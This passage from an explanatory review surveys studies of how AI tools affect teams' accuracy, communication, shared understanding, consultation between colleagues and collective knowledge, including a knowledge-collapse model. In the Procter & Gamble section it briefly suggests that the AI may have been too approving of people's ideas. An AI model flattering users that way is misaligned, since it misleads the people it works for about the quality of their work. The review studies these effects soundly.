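| 77% | 68% / 81% | 82% / 84% | 87% / 84% |
| 95% | 73% / 94% | 87% / 98% | 89% / 99% |

The harm from AI advice depends on the picture. When the AI was 95% certain, advice helped groups of every size. At 77%, advice still helped one person a great deal and five people slightly, but it made groups of ten a little less accurate. Groups most needed the benefit of more people on pictures the AI was unsure about, but advice in effect removed that benefit. On these pictures, ten unaided people did much better than one, while ten advised people did no better than one.

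Another 152 people saw both the AI's suggestion and how certain it was. Individually, they were about as accurate as those who saw only the suggestion. But on pictures where the AI was 40% certain, groups of ten were 62% accurate, compared with 53% for groups that saw only the suggestion.

Combining answers that people and AI produce separately works better. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses by people and AI systems. Mixed groups were the most accurate because people and AI made different mistakes, which partly cancelled out. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* (2024) found that people can improve a joint forecast even when they are less accurate than the AI, if different questions are hard for people and for the AI, and if their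 confidence matches how often they are right. In Shaw and Nave's experiments, AI access raised people's confidence even when the AI was wrong, so consulting an AI first could make their confidence a less reliable guide to their accuracy.

Unlike the simulated groups, a team can also talk. Natali et al. (2026) compared individuals using AI with groups using AI and found signs that the groups relied on it less. Discussion with peers seemed to improve performance more than AI did. But if all six members of the bookshop team read the same AI-written list of risks before the meeting, they may have less to tell each other.

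The same could happen across many teams. Guingrich and colleagues point out that millions of people use the same few systems, so a change to one of them could shift many people's beliefs in the same direction.

### A correct decision and a prepared team

The three ways of drawing the line give different advice about the bookshop team's planning:

| | By stage | By relative skill | By whether people form a view |
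|---|---|---|---|
| Velocity forecast | Delegate, since it is analysis | Delegate if the AI forecasts better | Check that past sprints are a fair guide |
| List of risks | Delegate, since it is analysis | Keep it while people find more risks | Have members think of risks themselves |
| Order of tasks | Keep it, since it is a choice | Delegate if the AI's order works better | Accept the AI's order only after questioning it |

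The stage rule looks weakest for the list of risks, because it would let a team delegate that task to AI even though it went worst for the AI-only team in the Vierra experiment. Caraeni and colleagues' four-way grid avoids this by taking into account how much unwritten knowledge a task requires. Relative skill is a better guide, but the tasks it favors delegating change whenever the AI improves. The third approach does not depend on which model the team uses, but it is harder to apply because a manager can see that someone approved a plan but not whether they thought about it.

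Most of the evidence for all three comes from studies in which one person makes a series of decisions. The researchers know the right answer to each, and they stop measuring once the person has answered. Vaccaro and colleagues note that their estimates do not cover learning, skill retention or the performance of organisations. Even the group results come mainly from combining the separate answers of people who did not have to carry out the decision together.

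Suppose an AI correctly puts the bookshop's refund task last because the contract is unsigned, and all six members accept the order without asking why. By the usual measure, they decided correctly. But if the client signs the contract early in the second week, they will still leave the refunds until last unless they know the contract was the reason. The automation experiments come closest to testing this, because some measured what people could do after the system stopped helping. However, they studied people running simulated equipment, not teams that had to change a plan together.

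## What happens to communication and shared understanding in teams that use AI?

The most direct way to test whether team members understand their task in compatible ways is to question each one alone and compare the answers, as Mathieu and colleagues did with pairs of students in a flight simulator. Studies of teams with AI mostly rely on less direct measures, such as members' ratings of their own team, records of what they discussed, or the quality of their work.

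### An AI's words in a later conversation

*Cognitive Spillover in Human-AI Teams* (Riedl, Savage and Zvelebilova, 2024) begins with people who used AI alone and then talked to another person. In this study, 97 people, mostly students, each used ChatGPT to answer five customer complaints, including one about films that kept buffering. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to be warm with some participants and formal with the others. Each participant then talked for about five minutes with an interviewer, who asked how a customer service team should handle complaints. The interviewer did not know which chatbot the participant had used.

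Anyone who has just answered complaints is likely to say "response" or "please", regardless of what the AI wrote. The researchers therefore compared each person's speech with the words their own chatbot had used and those the other kind of chatbot had used with someone else. "Sorry", for example, came up in 35 people's sessions with the warm chatbot and in only three with the formal one.

Each time people spoke, they used an average of 3.00 words from their own chatbot and 2.79 from the other kind. The difference is probably not due to chance (one-sided p = .02), but it is small, about one extra word for every five times a person spoke. Riedl and colleagues report roughly one extra word per 20-word utterance, which does not match these averages.

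It is less clear whether people's ideas changed along with their words. Participants also wrote strategies for handling complaints before and after they used the chatbot. If the chatbots had changed how they thought about the job, people with the same kind of chatbot should have given more similar answers afterwards than people with different kinds. The researchers found no significant difference, but the answers were short and the test could have missed a modest effect.

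A shared phrase makes a team's conversation easier, but it can also make a disagreement harder to notice, because people can use the same words for different ideas. Suppose all six members of the bookshop team prepare for a meeting with the same AI system, which calls every unsuccessful payment a "failed payment". They will arrive using the same phrase and may take this as a sign that they agree. But the page developer and the server developer had also both been using that phrase, and the tester's question revealed that they meant different things by it.

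### Twenty teams and a recorded assistant

In their second experiment, Riedl and colleagues added an AI assistant to 20 teams of three or four people (69 people in total). The teams met by video for 40 minutes, looked at pictures of treasure chests marked with gems and strange symbols, and had to work out the rules that determined each chest's curse. For example, a chest had the "octopus curse" if its gems did not touch.

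Every five to seven minutes, a voice introduced as an AI "Puzzle Master" gave a hint. Some teams heard useful hints and others heard misleading or irrelevant ones. The voice was either an actress's or robotic-sounding text-to-speech. Five teams worked with each of the four resulting versions of the assistant.

The hints changed what teams talked about. Teams discussed a curse more just after the assistant had mentioned it than at other times. One team mentioned the gems seven times in its first 15 minutes and called them "diamonds" every time. The assistant then gave an unhelpful hint about a curse the team had not discussed, and used the word "gems" in passing. The team turned to that curse but could not see the pattern the hint suggested. The next eight times it mentioned the gems, it used the word "gem". When a member later suspected that the hints were misleading, another replied, "We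 have to trust the Puzzle Master." The team did not finish the puzzle.

Planning meetings also have limited time. If an AI system opens the bookshop's meeting with a list of five risks, the team will probably discuss those five and may run out of time before anyone mentions the unsigned contract. This could happen even if everybody distrusts the list. In the puzzle experiment, 77% of participants did not consider the assistant part of their team, and those who got bad hints rated it less trustworthy. The hints still directed their attention.

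To measure shared mental models, the researchers asked each team member after the task to rate six statements, such as "my team knows specific strategies for completing various tasks". They counted members' mental models as more similar when their ratings were more similar.

| Version of the assistant | Change in use of the AI's names for the curses after a hint | Agreement between members' ratings |
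|---|---|---|
| Human voice, useful hints | +15 percentage points | Intermediate |
| Human voice, unhelpful hints | +11 | Lowest |
| Robotic voice, useful hints | +6 | Intermediate |
| Robotic voice, unhelpful hints | −1 | Highest |

Teams whose AI assistant gave bad hints in a robotic voice adopted none of its names for the curses, yet agreed most in their ratings. Riedl and colleagues suggest that these teams found it easy to treat the assistant as an outsider and united against it, whereas an assistant with a human-sounding voice was harder to exclude. The teams' use of pronouns gives this some support. Teams given bad hints in a human voice rarely said "we", and the researchers saw the strongest signs of cohesion in teams given bad hints in a robotic voice.

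However, the ratings are a weak measure of shared understanding. Three people who each strongly agree that their team "knows specific strategies" count as having similar models, even if each has a different strategy in mind. Asking each member separately to state the rule for the octopus curse would have been a better test.

The statistics are also doubtful. The paper reports F(3, 65) = 5.5 with a p-value of .041, but that result corresponds to a p-value of about .002. The 65 degrees of freedom imply that the test treated the 69 people as separate cases, although agreement is a property of a team and there were only 20 teams. With five teams per version, one unusual team could change the order in the table.

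Every team in the experiment had an assistant, so the experiment can compare good hints with bad ones, but it can't show whether a team without any AI would have agreed more or less. The paper describes one version as having "disrupted the natural alignment" of the members' mental models, but it has no measurement of that alignment without an assistant.

The teams also could not delegate work to the assistant, which played recordings at fixed times and could not answer a question, write a plan or solve part of the puzzle. The researchers chose this design so that they could trace changes in the conversation to particular hints, which would be much harder with a chatbot that responds to the team. The experiment therefore examines the effects of an AI speaking in a meeting, not of an AI doing the team's work.

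### Replacing a colleague with an AI

People did hand over work in a much larger experiment, reported in *Collaborating with AI Agents* (Ju and Aral, 2026). In it, 2,234 people made online advertisements for a think tank's annual report. Some worked with another person and the rest with an AI agent based on GPT-4o. Partners shared a workspace where they could send messages, write and edit the text, and choose or generate pictures. The AI could do all of this, but only a human could submit an ad. Participants didn't learn until afterwards whether their partner was a person.

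| | Two people | One person with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ads per person | 3.8 | 5.8 |
| Ads per team | 7.6 | 5.8 |
| Messages sent per person | 22 | 35 |
| Share of the text that a person's partner wrote | 50% | 58% |

Ju and Aral emphasise that people with AI made 50% more ads each. A pair of people still made more ads than one person with AI, according to the averages in the table, which are calculated from Ju and Aral's totals and percentages. Output per person matters more to an employer who pays by the hour. But for a manager with two people and a fixed deadline, the relevant comparison is between the two working together and each working with their own AI.

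People who worked with AI sent more messages. The share of messages about the task was about nine percentage points higher, and the share that was social or emotional was about eleven points lower. They also edited the text directly 73% less often. Much of their messaging seems to have replaced editing, since a person who asks the AI for a new headline does not have to type one. The increase in messages in this experiment does not mean that colleagues talked more, because people in the AI condition had no human colleague to talk to.

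Pairs of people who devoted a larger share of their messages to socializing made more ads, about 0.4 more per person for every ten percentage points. There was no such link among people working with AI. The study did not control how people talked, so partners who get on well may both chat more and work faster. Still, the result fits the idea that human partners have to build some trust before they can coordinate easily, and that this effort helps little with an AI.

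Suspecting that a partner was an AI may also have affected conversation. The researchers counted undecided answers as a belief that the partner was an AI, so only 57% of people with human partners were classed as recognising that their partner was human. Those who recognised this sent about five more messages than the rest, but the social share of their messages was about the same.

On a seven-point scale, outside raters scored the text from teams that used AI 0.32 points higher, but scored the pictures from those teams 0.14 points lower. Ju and Aral then ran about 2,000 of the ads on the social network X, where people saw them almost five million times. Ads from the two kinds of team did about equally well.

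The ads made with AI were also more alike. The researchers used a language model to turn each ad's text into a list of numbers, so that similar texts got similar numbers, and then calculated how far each ad was from the average ad in its condition. This distance was 0.09 smaller with AI, compared with a baseline of about 0.30 in their statistical model. The more text people left to the AI, the more typical their ads were. People whose messages were mostly about the task did not show this loss of variety, perhaps because they gave the AI more specific instructions, though the researchers did not test this.

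Different teams' ads were alike because the same model helped write them for all 1,258 people who had AI. One person making six ads would probably not notice this. An agency that asked ten teams for different ideas would be more likely to notice, since it would be paying for variety it did not get. Fügener and colleagues found a similar problem in simulated groups they built from people with the same AI adviser.

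Similar ads aren't evidence of shared understanding. Two developers whose AI systems write nearly identical plans may never have read each other's, and neither may be able to explain why the plans put refunds last.

The experiment's main limitation is that it compared human pairs with one person using AI, and had no condition in which people worked alone. Some of the differences could therefore come from removing a colleague rather than adding AI. Each team in the AI condition also had only one human, so the experiment could not measure whether people understood the task in the same way.

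### Adding an AI to a pair of colleagues

A field experiment at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble included the missing comparisons. *The Cybernetic Teammate* reports on 791 employees who spent a day in 2024 developing ideas for new products, packaging or marketing in their own business units. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or in pairs, with or without an AI tool built on GPT-4. Each pair combined a research and development specialist with a colleague from the commercial side, as the company's small teams do. Expert judges then rated the proposals without knowing how anyone had worked.

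| | Quality compared with one person without AI | Average length | Among the best tenth of proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | | 381 words | 5.8% |
| Pair | +0.24 standard deviations | 412 words | 9.5% |
| One person with AI | +0.37 | 886 words | 7.7% |
| Pair with AI | +0.39 | 925 words | 15.0% |

People working alone with AI did at least as well as pairs without it. Pairs with AI scored slightly higher than pairs without it, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = .24). Pairs with AI also had the largest share of top proposals, but their lead over pairs without AI could be due to chance too.

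AI raised quality by 0.37 standard deviations for individuals but by only 0.15 for pairs, who already had a colleague. From this difference, the researchers estimate that about 60% of the individuals' gain came from AI doing a teammate's job. This estimate is very rough, because the true gain for pairs could be zero or as large as the gain for individuals.

AI also changed whose knowledge went into the proposals. When people worked alone without AI, research specialists tended to make technical proposals and commercial staff market-focused ones. With AI this difference disappeared. Proposals from pairs without AI formed two clusters, one technical and one commercial, and the researchers suggest that the type depended on which partner had more influence. Proposals from pairs with AI mostly fell between the two.

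The change in the pairs could have two explanations. The AI may have helped the less influential partner contribute, for instance by giving the commercial partner a technical vocabulary, in which case each would have learned something about what the other knew. Or it may have supplied whatever the dominant partner lacked, so that the pair never had to combine their knowledge. Either would produce a balanced proposal, but in the second case the research specialist would have no better sense of what to ask a commercial colleague next time.

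Other results suggest that some people were less familiar with their AI-assisted proposals. Everyone came up with five ideas and chose one to develop. Pairs without AI chose their best idea about half the time, compared with roughly 37% for individuals and pairs with AI. A random choice would succeed 20% of the time. The researchers suggest that the AI may have been too approving, or that people had thought less deeply about ideas they had developed with its help. The chosen ideas were still better on average with AI, because the ideas were better overall.

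Many participants kept more than three quarters of the AI's sentences in their final text, while others kept none. Participants may have thought about the sentences they kept, but a pair that submits 925 words, most of them from an AI, has more to read and discuss than a pair that wrote 412 words itself.

As at Vierra, the pairs with AI produced better work than the individuals without it, and nobody compared what the members understood. The researchers recorded and transcribed the pairs' conversations, but their main results are about the proposals and how people felt. Participants with AI reported more enthusiasm and less frustration. The researchers note that less friction may not be an advantage in the long run, because some disagreement helps people explore ideas. Most partners barely knew each other and worked together for only one day, so they had little need for a transactive memory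 and little time to build one.

### Facts that only one member has

Planning often depends on whether people mention what only they know. Suppose three members of the bookshop team are choosing a payment provider. All three know of two advantages of provider A. Provider B has three advantages, each known to a different member. All three prefer A because each knows of two advantages for A and only one for B, but they would prefer B if they shared what they know.

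Psychologists call this kind of task a hidden profile, and Stasser and Titus's study of fictional candidates was an early example. Groups tend to return to facts everyone already has, argue for their first preferences, and trust information more when somebody else confirms it.

Zercher, Jussupow and colleagues (2025), in *How Can Teams Benefit From AI Team Members?*, gave such a task to 215 people in 81 teams. Some teams had no AI, and others had a ChatGPT-based team member that held the relevant knowledge in one place. In the rest, the AI's knowledge was partial and lopsided, much like the human members' knowledge.

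Teams whose AI had the central store of knowledge made correct decisions more often than teams without AI, and their discussions suffered less from the usual problems. Teams whose AI had only partial knowledge did no better than teams without AI. Their discussions improved a little, but members mistrusted the AI and made poor use of the information it provided.

Trusting AI more would not always help a team. In the example of the payment providers, an AI given the same facts as one of the members would also recommend provider A. This would add a fourth vote for the wrong choice, and it would be reasonable to mistrust the AI.

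Real teams can move closer to the better condition by giving an AI system their documents. But if only the product owner remembers the client's old complaint about lost reservations, the AI will not have it, and a tidy summary of the written facts could make the team think nothing is missing. The team will do best if members know which facts the AI has and give priority to telling each other what they know that isn't written down.

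Even when the AI has every fact, a team can get the right answer from it without learning the reasons. For example, all six members agreed to put the refund task last without learning why it belonged there.

The experiment by Zercher and colleagues was exploratory, and they used questionnaires, videos of the discussions and chat logs to work out why teams succeeded or failed. Because assignment was random, the differences in accuracy can be attributed to the experimental conditions, but the explanations for them, such as mistrust, are hypotheses for later experiments to test.

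### Do people consult their colleagues less?

When the tester asks the server developer how long the shop keeps a book reserved, she learns the answer and that he is the person to ask, and he learns that she is about to test reservations. According to Wegner and colleagues' account of transactive memory, people keep their knowledge of who knows what up to date through experiences like this. An AI system with access to the code could have told her "ten minutes" sooner, but she and the developer would have learned nothing about each other.

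Interviews in *The GenAI Who Knew Too Little* (Meske, Hermanns and Brachten, 2026) provide some evidence that people often turned to AI before a colleague. The 14 interviewees regularly used AI for tasks such as writing and programming, and 11 used it daily or almost daily.

Some questions people ask an AI would not have gone to a colleague anyway. The participants also described using AI in place of search engines, and someone who asks a chatbot how to fix a spreadsheet formula might never have interrupted anyone about it. The study had only 14 participants, all regular users, so it can't show how many questions have moved from colleagues to AI or how common the change is.

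The study is more informative about what people miss when they ask an AI instead of a colleague. Participants said the AI waited for instructions and seldom asked a question back or offered a different opinion. It could pick up their background during a conversation but lost it when they opened a new one. Colleagues knew what the participants were working on, and those with relevant expertise sometimes approached them unprompted. In terms of transactive memory, the participants knew what the AI could help with, but it kept no lasting record of what they knew. For example, it could not tell the tester that the server developer had asked about the same thing that morning unless somebody had given it that information.

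The participants also said that they checked the AI's answers, particularly on facts, and often trusted colleagues without checking. One was inclined to accept whatever a supervisor said. Asking AI instead of a colleague could therefore sometimes lead to more scrutiny. But the participants were describing their own habits, and in Shaw and Nave's experiments people accepted most of the wrong answers they received.

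*When AI Joins the Team!* (Annunziata, Choudhuri and colleagues, 2026) reports figures on consultation in software teams from a survey of 152 professionals. It cites earlier work by Ferino and colleagues that lists fewer interruptions among the benefits of AI for developers, and fewer opportunities for mentoring among the drawbacks. An avoided interruption may often also be a lost opportunity for mentoring, since a junior developer's question interrupts the senior developer who answers it.

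The survey measured consultation by how often respondents said they worked with colleagues in other functions, engaged with teammates from different backgrounds, and requested technical support. Respondents also reported how well they knew what AI could and could not do compared with themselves. Those who scored one standard deviation higher on this awareness scored about a quarter of a standard deviation higher on consultation.

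This is evidence that AI does not always replace colleagues, but it does not show that using more AI leads to more consultation. The question was about awareness, not amount of use, and all the respondents already used AI for at least about half of their work. Cause and effect could run either way. A developer who knows that the AI cannot judge what a client wants may go to the product owner, and a developer who often talks to the product owner may learn from those conversations what the AI gets wrong.

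People's answers to the consultation questions were not very consistent with each other either. Cronbach's alpha, which measures this consistency, was .40, while researchers usually look for at least .70. Annunziata and colleagues point out that alpha tends to be low for three-question scales and rely on another measure of reliability, which does exceed .70. A noisy scale can make a real link look weaker than it is. It also makes the link harder to interpret, because working across functions and asking for technical help may not change together.

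People who reported more consultation also reported fewer problems with knowledge stuck in one part of the team or with one person, which fits the theory of transactive memory. However, the survey did not establish that awareness leads to fewer such problems through consultation, because the combined effect could be due to chance (p = .12).

For coordination, by contrast, people who worked more smoothly with AI reported fewer breakdowns in communication, though they did not communicate with colleagues noticeably more or less often. Annunziata and colleagues take this to mean that AI directly improved the quality of communication, perhaps by helping people write documentation and summaries. This was the strongest link with AI in the survey, but the published fit statistics imply that it rests on only about 50 of the 152 respondents, probably because many others skipped questions or answered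 "I don't know". The link might also exist because well-run teams are good at both using AI and communicating.

All these answers come from individuals describing their own teams. A developer who gets answers to all her questions may think knowledge flows freely, but a newcomer on the same team might disagree. To measure a team's transactive memory, researchers would need to ask several members who knows what, and then check whether their answers were right.

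An AI system changed who talked to whom in a randomised field experiment with 316 employees in 42 teams. The system could draw on the company's internal information as well as its general training. HCL Review's *Grounded GenAI Rewires Work* (2026), a podcast summary of the research, reports that it made employees more central in their organisation's networks for collaborating and sharing knowledge. Colleagues sought out specialists more than before, while generalists had the larger gains in productivity.

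The summary does not report the size of these effects, but the finding suggests that it matters what information the AI can access. A general chatbot can explain an error code, so the tester may not need to ask a colleague. A system with access to the team's records might also show her who solved the same problem last month, which could lead to a conversation that would not otherwise have happened. Or it might make the specialist better informed, so that more people go to her with questions. The summary does not specify which of these happened.

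A person can become more central in a team's network without the team talking more. If the developer on the payment link answers more of the team's questions while the other five talk to each other less, she becomes more central, but the number of conversations may stay the same. The team would also depend on her more. HCL Review recommends that companies watch for overload in their networks.

According to Meske and colleagues, Bienefeld and others (2023) also linked access to an AI's knowledge with more sharing of suggestions and information between team members. An AI's answer can start a conversation if people bring it to the group. For example, the tester who gets the answer "ten minutes" from an AI might still mention it in the next meeting, and the page developer might then say that customers need fifteen.

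The available studies are compatible with a decline in quick factual questions and a rise in conversations about things the AI cannot settle, but they do not support a general claim that AI reduces consultation. Such a shift could still weaken transactive memory, because people often learn who knows something by asking quick questions, before they need that person's help with something difficult.

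### Which outcomes the studies measured

The findings are easier to compare by what the researchers recorded than by whether AI came out well.

| | Talk | Shared understanding | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzle teams with a recorded assistant | Words and topics | Agreement between members' ratings of their team | Not compared with agreement |
| Ads by two people or one person with AI | Number and kind of messages | Impossible to compare with only one person in the AI condition | Number of ads, ratings and clicks |
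| Product ideas at Procter & Gamble | Recorded, but not among the main results | Not among the main results | Experts' ratings |
| Teams with unevenly shared facts | Discussions and chats with the AI | Indirect, from how teams handled the facts | Correct decisions |
| Survey of software professionals | People's own estimates of how often they consult | People's own reports of problems in their teams | Not measured |

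The evidence on performance is the strongest, because both the advertising and the product experiments used random assignment, large samples and independent judges. There is also good evidence that AI changes what people talk about and how. The most direct evidence on shared understanding is ratings from 20 puzzle teams, but those teams never delegated anything.

In the sprint-planning experiment at Vierra, a whole team delegated its plan to AI, but nobody measured what the members understood. To study how delegation affects shared understanding, researchers would have to let some teams delegate a plan and others make their own, question the members separately, and question them again some weeks later. The laboratory teams worked together for a day at most, while the bookshop team would not need its shared understanding until the second Monday of the sprint.

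## Why might a team or firm delegate more than is good for it?

A team that lets AI write its plan saves time at once, but may lose time later if something forces it to change the plan. By a simple rule, delegating the planning pays when

h > p × r

Here h is the hours saved, p is the chance of a disruption, and r is the extra hours the team needs to recover because it did not do the planning itself. The team breaks even when p = h / r.

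In the Vierra sprints, the AI-only team spent 1.42 hours less on planning than the hybrid team and took 3.3 hours longer to recover from the client's change. With these figures, delegating would save time on average if the chance of such a change were below about 43% (1.42/3.3). This only illustrates the rule, because each figure comes from a single team.

The result also depends on what the AI replaces. The AI-only team spent 4.12 fewer hours planning than the people-only team and took 2.7 hours longer to recover from a disruption, so delegating would save time overall even if a disruption were certain.

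The rule leaves out a lot. Because the client did ask for a change, planning and recovery alone should have put the AI-only team 1.9 hours behind the hybrid team. Instead it finished 3.5 hours ahead, and differences between the people on the two teams could easily explain that.

### Why savings are easier to see than losses

A team could apply the rule if it knew all three numbers, but it sees the saved hours the same week, while the extra hours come only if something goes wrong, perhaps months later. Even then they are hard to recognise. If the bookshop team spends six hours dealing with a change, nobody can tell whether three would have been enough if the members had planned together.

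The management researcher Ed Anderson, in *Workers Better — And Organizations Worse*, describes a supply chain consultant who admits to being a poor programmer but used AI to generate 7,000 lines of code in five minutes. That gain is easier to see than technical debt, the shortcuts in software that save work now but create more later.

Anderson and his colleagues ran simulations and interviewed people ranging from junior developers to chief information officers. They concluded that on long projects technical debt can cancel much of AI's early benefit. Inexperienced workers gain most from AI at first but are worse at spotting the debt, so Anderson thinks organisations with many of them should rely on AI less.

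The person who saves time by delegating may also do little of the extra work that results. Suppose the product owner normally does the planning, and AI saves her the 1.42 hours. If a disruption takes the six members 3.3 extra hours in total, her equal share is 0.55 hours. She still saves time even if a disruption is certain, although the team as a whole loses time on average whenever the chance of a disruption is above 43%.

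Recovery may also get harder with each plan the team delegates. In this invented example, the chance of a disruption is 30% per sprint, and every delegated sprint adds an hour to the next recovery because the members understand less of the project:

| Sprint | Hours saved | Extra hours to recover | Average loss per sprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.42 | 3.3 | 0.99 |
| 2 | 1.42 | 4.3 | 1.29 |
| 3 | 1.42 | 5.3 | 1.59 |
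| 4 | 1.42 | 6.3 | 1.89 |

From the third sprint on, the losses from delegating outweigh the savings. But there is a 49% chance that the first two sprints pass without a disruption, and without one the team has no sign that anything has changed. Going back to planning together would also take longer by then, because the members would first have to catch up on two sprints.

### The knowledge-collapse model

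People can delegate too much even when they judge their own interests correctly. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) shows how this could happen, using a mathematical model of a community whose members learn from one another.

MIT Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026) distinguishes general knowledge, such as how shares and bonds work, from context-specific knowledge, such as how much risk a particular investor can afford. People need both to decide well, and often gain both through the same effort. In the paper's example, an engineer tracks down a rare bug and benefits mainly from fixing her own system. If she also explains the bug on Stack Overflow, a public question-and-answer site for programmers, the benefit goes mostly to other people.

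In the model, everyone tries to predict two unknown quantities, one general and one specific to their own situation. A prediction counts as right if it is within one unit of the truth. The precision of someone's knowledge is 1 divided by the variance of their error, and a precision of X gives them this chance of being right:

S(X) = 2Φ(√X) − 1

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A precision of 1 gives a 68% chance, 2 gives 84%, 4 gives 95% and 5 gives 97%.

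The rest of the model comes down to three equations, written here with simpler symbols:

1. **What a person gains:** U = A·S(X) + B·S(X)·S(Y) − e^α/α. X is the precision of general knowledge, Y is the precision of her knowledge of her own situation, and e is her effort. A is the value of getting the general part right, and B is the extra value of getting both parts right. The last term is the cost of effort, and α (which is above 1) sets how steeply it rises.
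2. **What she knows about her own situation:** Y = b + k·e + T. This adds what she knew already (b), what she learns through effort (k·e) and the accuracy of the AI's advice (T).
3. **What the community knows in the next period:** 1/X′ = 1/(X + m·N·e) + D. N is the size of the community that pools its knowledge, m is how much a unit of effort adds to the common stock, and D is how much the general facts change between periods.

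The first equation multiplies S(X) by S(Y), so the two kinds of knowledge are complements, meaning each makes the other more valuable. Getting only the specific part right is worth nothing. For example, a doctor who records every symptom can't treat a disease she doesn't understand.

The AI's advice, by contrast, replaces effort. Suppose a certain amount of effort adds 1 to Y. If Y starts at 1, that effort raises the person's chance of getting the specific part right from 68% to 84%. If the AI has already raised Y to 4, the same effort raises the chance only from 95% to 97%, so it makes sense for her to put in less.

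But her effort would also have added to the general knowledge that everyone uses, an effect on others that economists call an externality. Her contribution is too small to make a noticeable difference to her, so she ignores it, and everyone else ignores theirs for the same reason.

General knowledge then shrinks because it keeps going out of date. Suppose X is 2, the community adds 2 each period, and D is 0.25. The third equation gives 1/4 + 0.25 = 0.5, so X stays at 2. If AI halves the community's contribution to 1, X falls and settles at about 1.56, and the chance of getting the general part right drops from 84% to 79%. In the full model, X falls further because effort is worth less when general knowledge is poor, so people contribute even less.

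Whether the decline stops depends on the elasticity of effort, the percentage by which effort changes when the reward for it changes by 1%. In the model, this elasticity is 1/(α − 1). With an elasticity of 1, a 10% cut in the reward reduces effort by 10%. With an elasticity of 4, the same cut reduces effort by about a third.

If the elasticity is below 4, general knowledge settles at a lower level but survives. Above 4, the community can end up with plenty of general knowledge if it starts above a tipping point, but otherwise it ends up with none. More accurate AI raises the tipping point, and beyond a certain accuracy the community loses all its general knowledge however much it starts with.

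More accurate AI can therefore leave people worse off, even when the elasticity is below 4. Modest improvements in accuracy may do more good than harm. But as accuracy rises, each further improvement helps less, and each loss of general knowledge hurts more because less of it remains. In the extreme case, people receive excellent advice about their own situations but no longer know enough to use it.

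### From a community to a team

Acemoglu and colleagues model a community so large that no single member affects it noticeably. For the same thing to happen in a team of six, several conditions would have to hold:

- **Members need common knowledge to use the AI's advice, and the AI can't supply it.** If an AI tells the bookshop team to leave refunds until last, the members need to know about the unsigned contract to judge when that advice is out of date. But an AI system with access to the contract could explain this too.
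- **They gain this knowledge mainly as a by-product of their own work.** This seems plausible for developers who learn how the shop works by solving problems in its code.
- **They ignore the benefit to their colleagues.** This is much less plausible. In a team of six, people can see who contributes, they can agree to plan together, and a manager can insist on it. People in the model also live for only one period, whereas a developer can use what she learns again in the next sprint.
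- **The knowledge goes out of date unless people renew it.** This is likely when the code and the client's wishes keep changing.

The model also leaves out misunderstandings like the one the bookshop team had over "failed payment". Everyone in the modelled community sees the same pooled information and draws the same conclusions from it, so they cannot misunderstand each other and never need to know who knows what.

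If one of a large firm's 50 teams discovers why a payment provider's refunds keep failing, most of the benefit of writing down the cause goes to the other 49. The person who writes it down may get no credit, and if an AI fixes the fault, that person no longer has their own reason to investigate.

### Objections to the model

Robbins objects in *Your LLM needs a grandmother* that everyone in the model is identical and learns only for their own benefit. Real communities also have experienced members who spend much of their effort passing knowledge on, as grandmothers do in families. These people still have reasons to teach when AI gives novices good advice.

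Adding experienced members to the third equation can keep knowledge from collapsing to zero. If D is 0.25 and they add 0.5 each period, X stays at about 1.2 even if nobody else learns anything, which gives everyone a 72% chance of getting the general part right.

It could still decline. Acemoglu and colleagues consider a case in which AI steadily generates new knowledge without human effort. They find that general knowledge then stays above zero but still falls as AI advice becomes more accurate. Teams also need junior members to gain experience. A senior developer who can explain the payment code probably learned it by doing the work that a junior developer now gives to AI.

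Another weakness is that nobody has measured the elasticity of effort, which Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, consider the most important thing to measure. They expect it to vary, because licences, legal liability and reputations give doctors, lawyers and engineers reasons to keep learning. They suggest studying teams or firms that receive AI assistants at different times, and recording how much people add to shared documents and how many stop contributing. Such studies would measure the short-run response, but collapse depends on what happens over many years.

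The threshold of 4 can also change. In an extension of the model, Acemoglu and colleagues let people's contribution to general knowledge fall by a smaller proportion than their effort. If halving effort cuts the contribution by only 29%, the threshold doubles to 8. A team that learns most of what it needs in the first half hour of a planning meeting would be safer for the same reason.

Kallel and El Louadi also criticise the assumption that AI adds nothing to general knowledge. AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts protein shapes, has given biologists knowledge they can all use. An AI assistant can also help a developer document a one-off repair for colleagues. This is a fair criticism of the basic model, but Acemoglu and colleagues also analyse versions in which AI creates general knowledge or helps people pool it. Their main conclusions hold as long as these effects are not too strong.

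People might also use the effort they save to solve harder problems and share what they learn, which could increase general knowledge. Kallel and El Louadi say the model's central mechanism would fail if this happened systematically.

The evidence so far is ambiguous. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that the number of questions on Stack Overflow fell by about a quarter, relative to comparable sites, in the six months after ChatGPT's release. The drop fits the model, but people may have moved the same discussions to private chats and company wikis.

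Acemoglu and colleagues and their critics largely agree that knowledge should be pooled better. In the model, pooling knowledge across a larger community always raises welfare and makes knowledge collapse less likely. Acemoglu and colleagues also analyse a rule under which regulators would suppress AI advice until general knowledge recovered, then permanently limit how accurate the advice could be. Kallel and El Louadi doubt that this is politically feasible, since no company wants to make its own product worse, and they prefer stronger pooling.

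Pooling knowledge has limits too. In very large communities, the threshold of AI accuracy at which collapse becomes inevitable grows only with the logarithm of the community's size, so doubling that threshold requires roughly squaring the size. People in the model also absorb all the pooled knowledge without effort, whereas a wiki page helps a real team only if someone reads it.

### Five years in a simulated team

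In the knowledge-collapse model, people lose common knowledge because they make less effort. A team could also lose it while its members become more skilled. Figge, Anderson and Lewis simulated this in a 2026 paper in *Strategic Organization*, tracking individual, collective and AI knowledge over five years. The McCombs School of Business summarises their results in *AI: Not Always a Team Player*.

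The main steps form a loop:

1. AI helps people with their own jobs, so they learn faster and the team becomes more productive.
2. At first, this also increases what the team knows collectively.
3. People become more specialised and find it harder to explain their work or follow their colleagues' work.
4. The team then forgets common knowledge faster than it gains it.
5. People learn more slowly without that common knowledge, and productivity falls.

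With typical settings, productivity rose to 12.5 times its starting level but began to fall after six months. Three years later it was only three times the starting level.

The summary compares "collective knowledge" with forgetting, which may mean that after five weeks the team was collectively forgetting faster than it was learning. If so, it would have been losing common knowledge for several months while its productivity was still rising. A manager who judged the AI by the team's output in the first six months would have seen only success.

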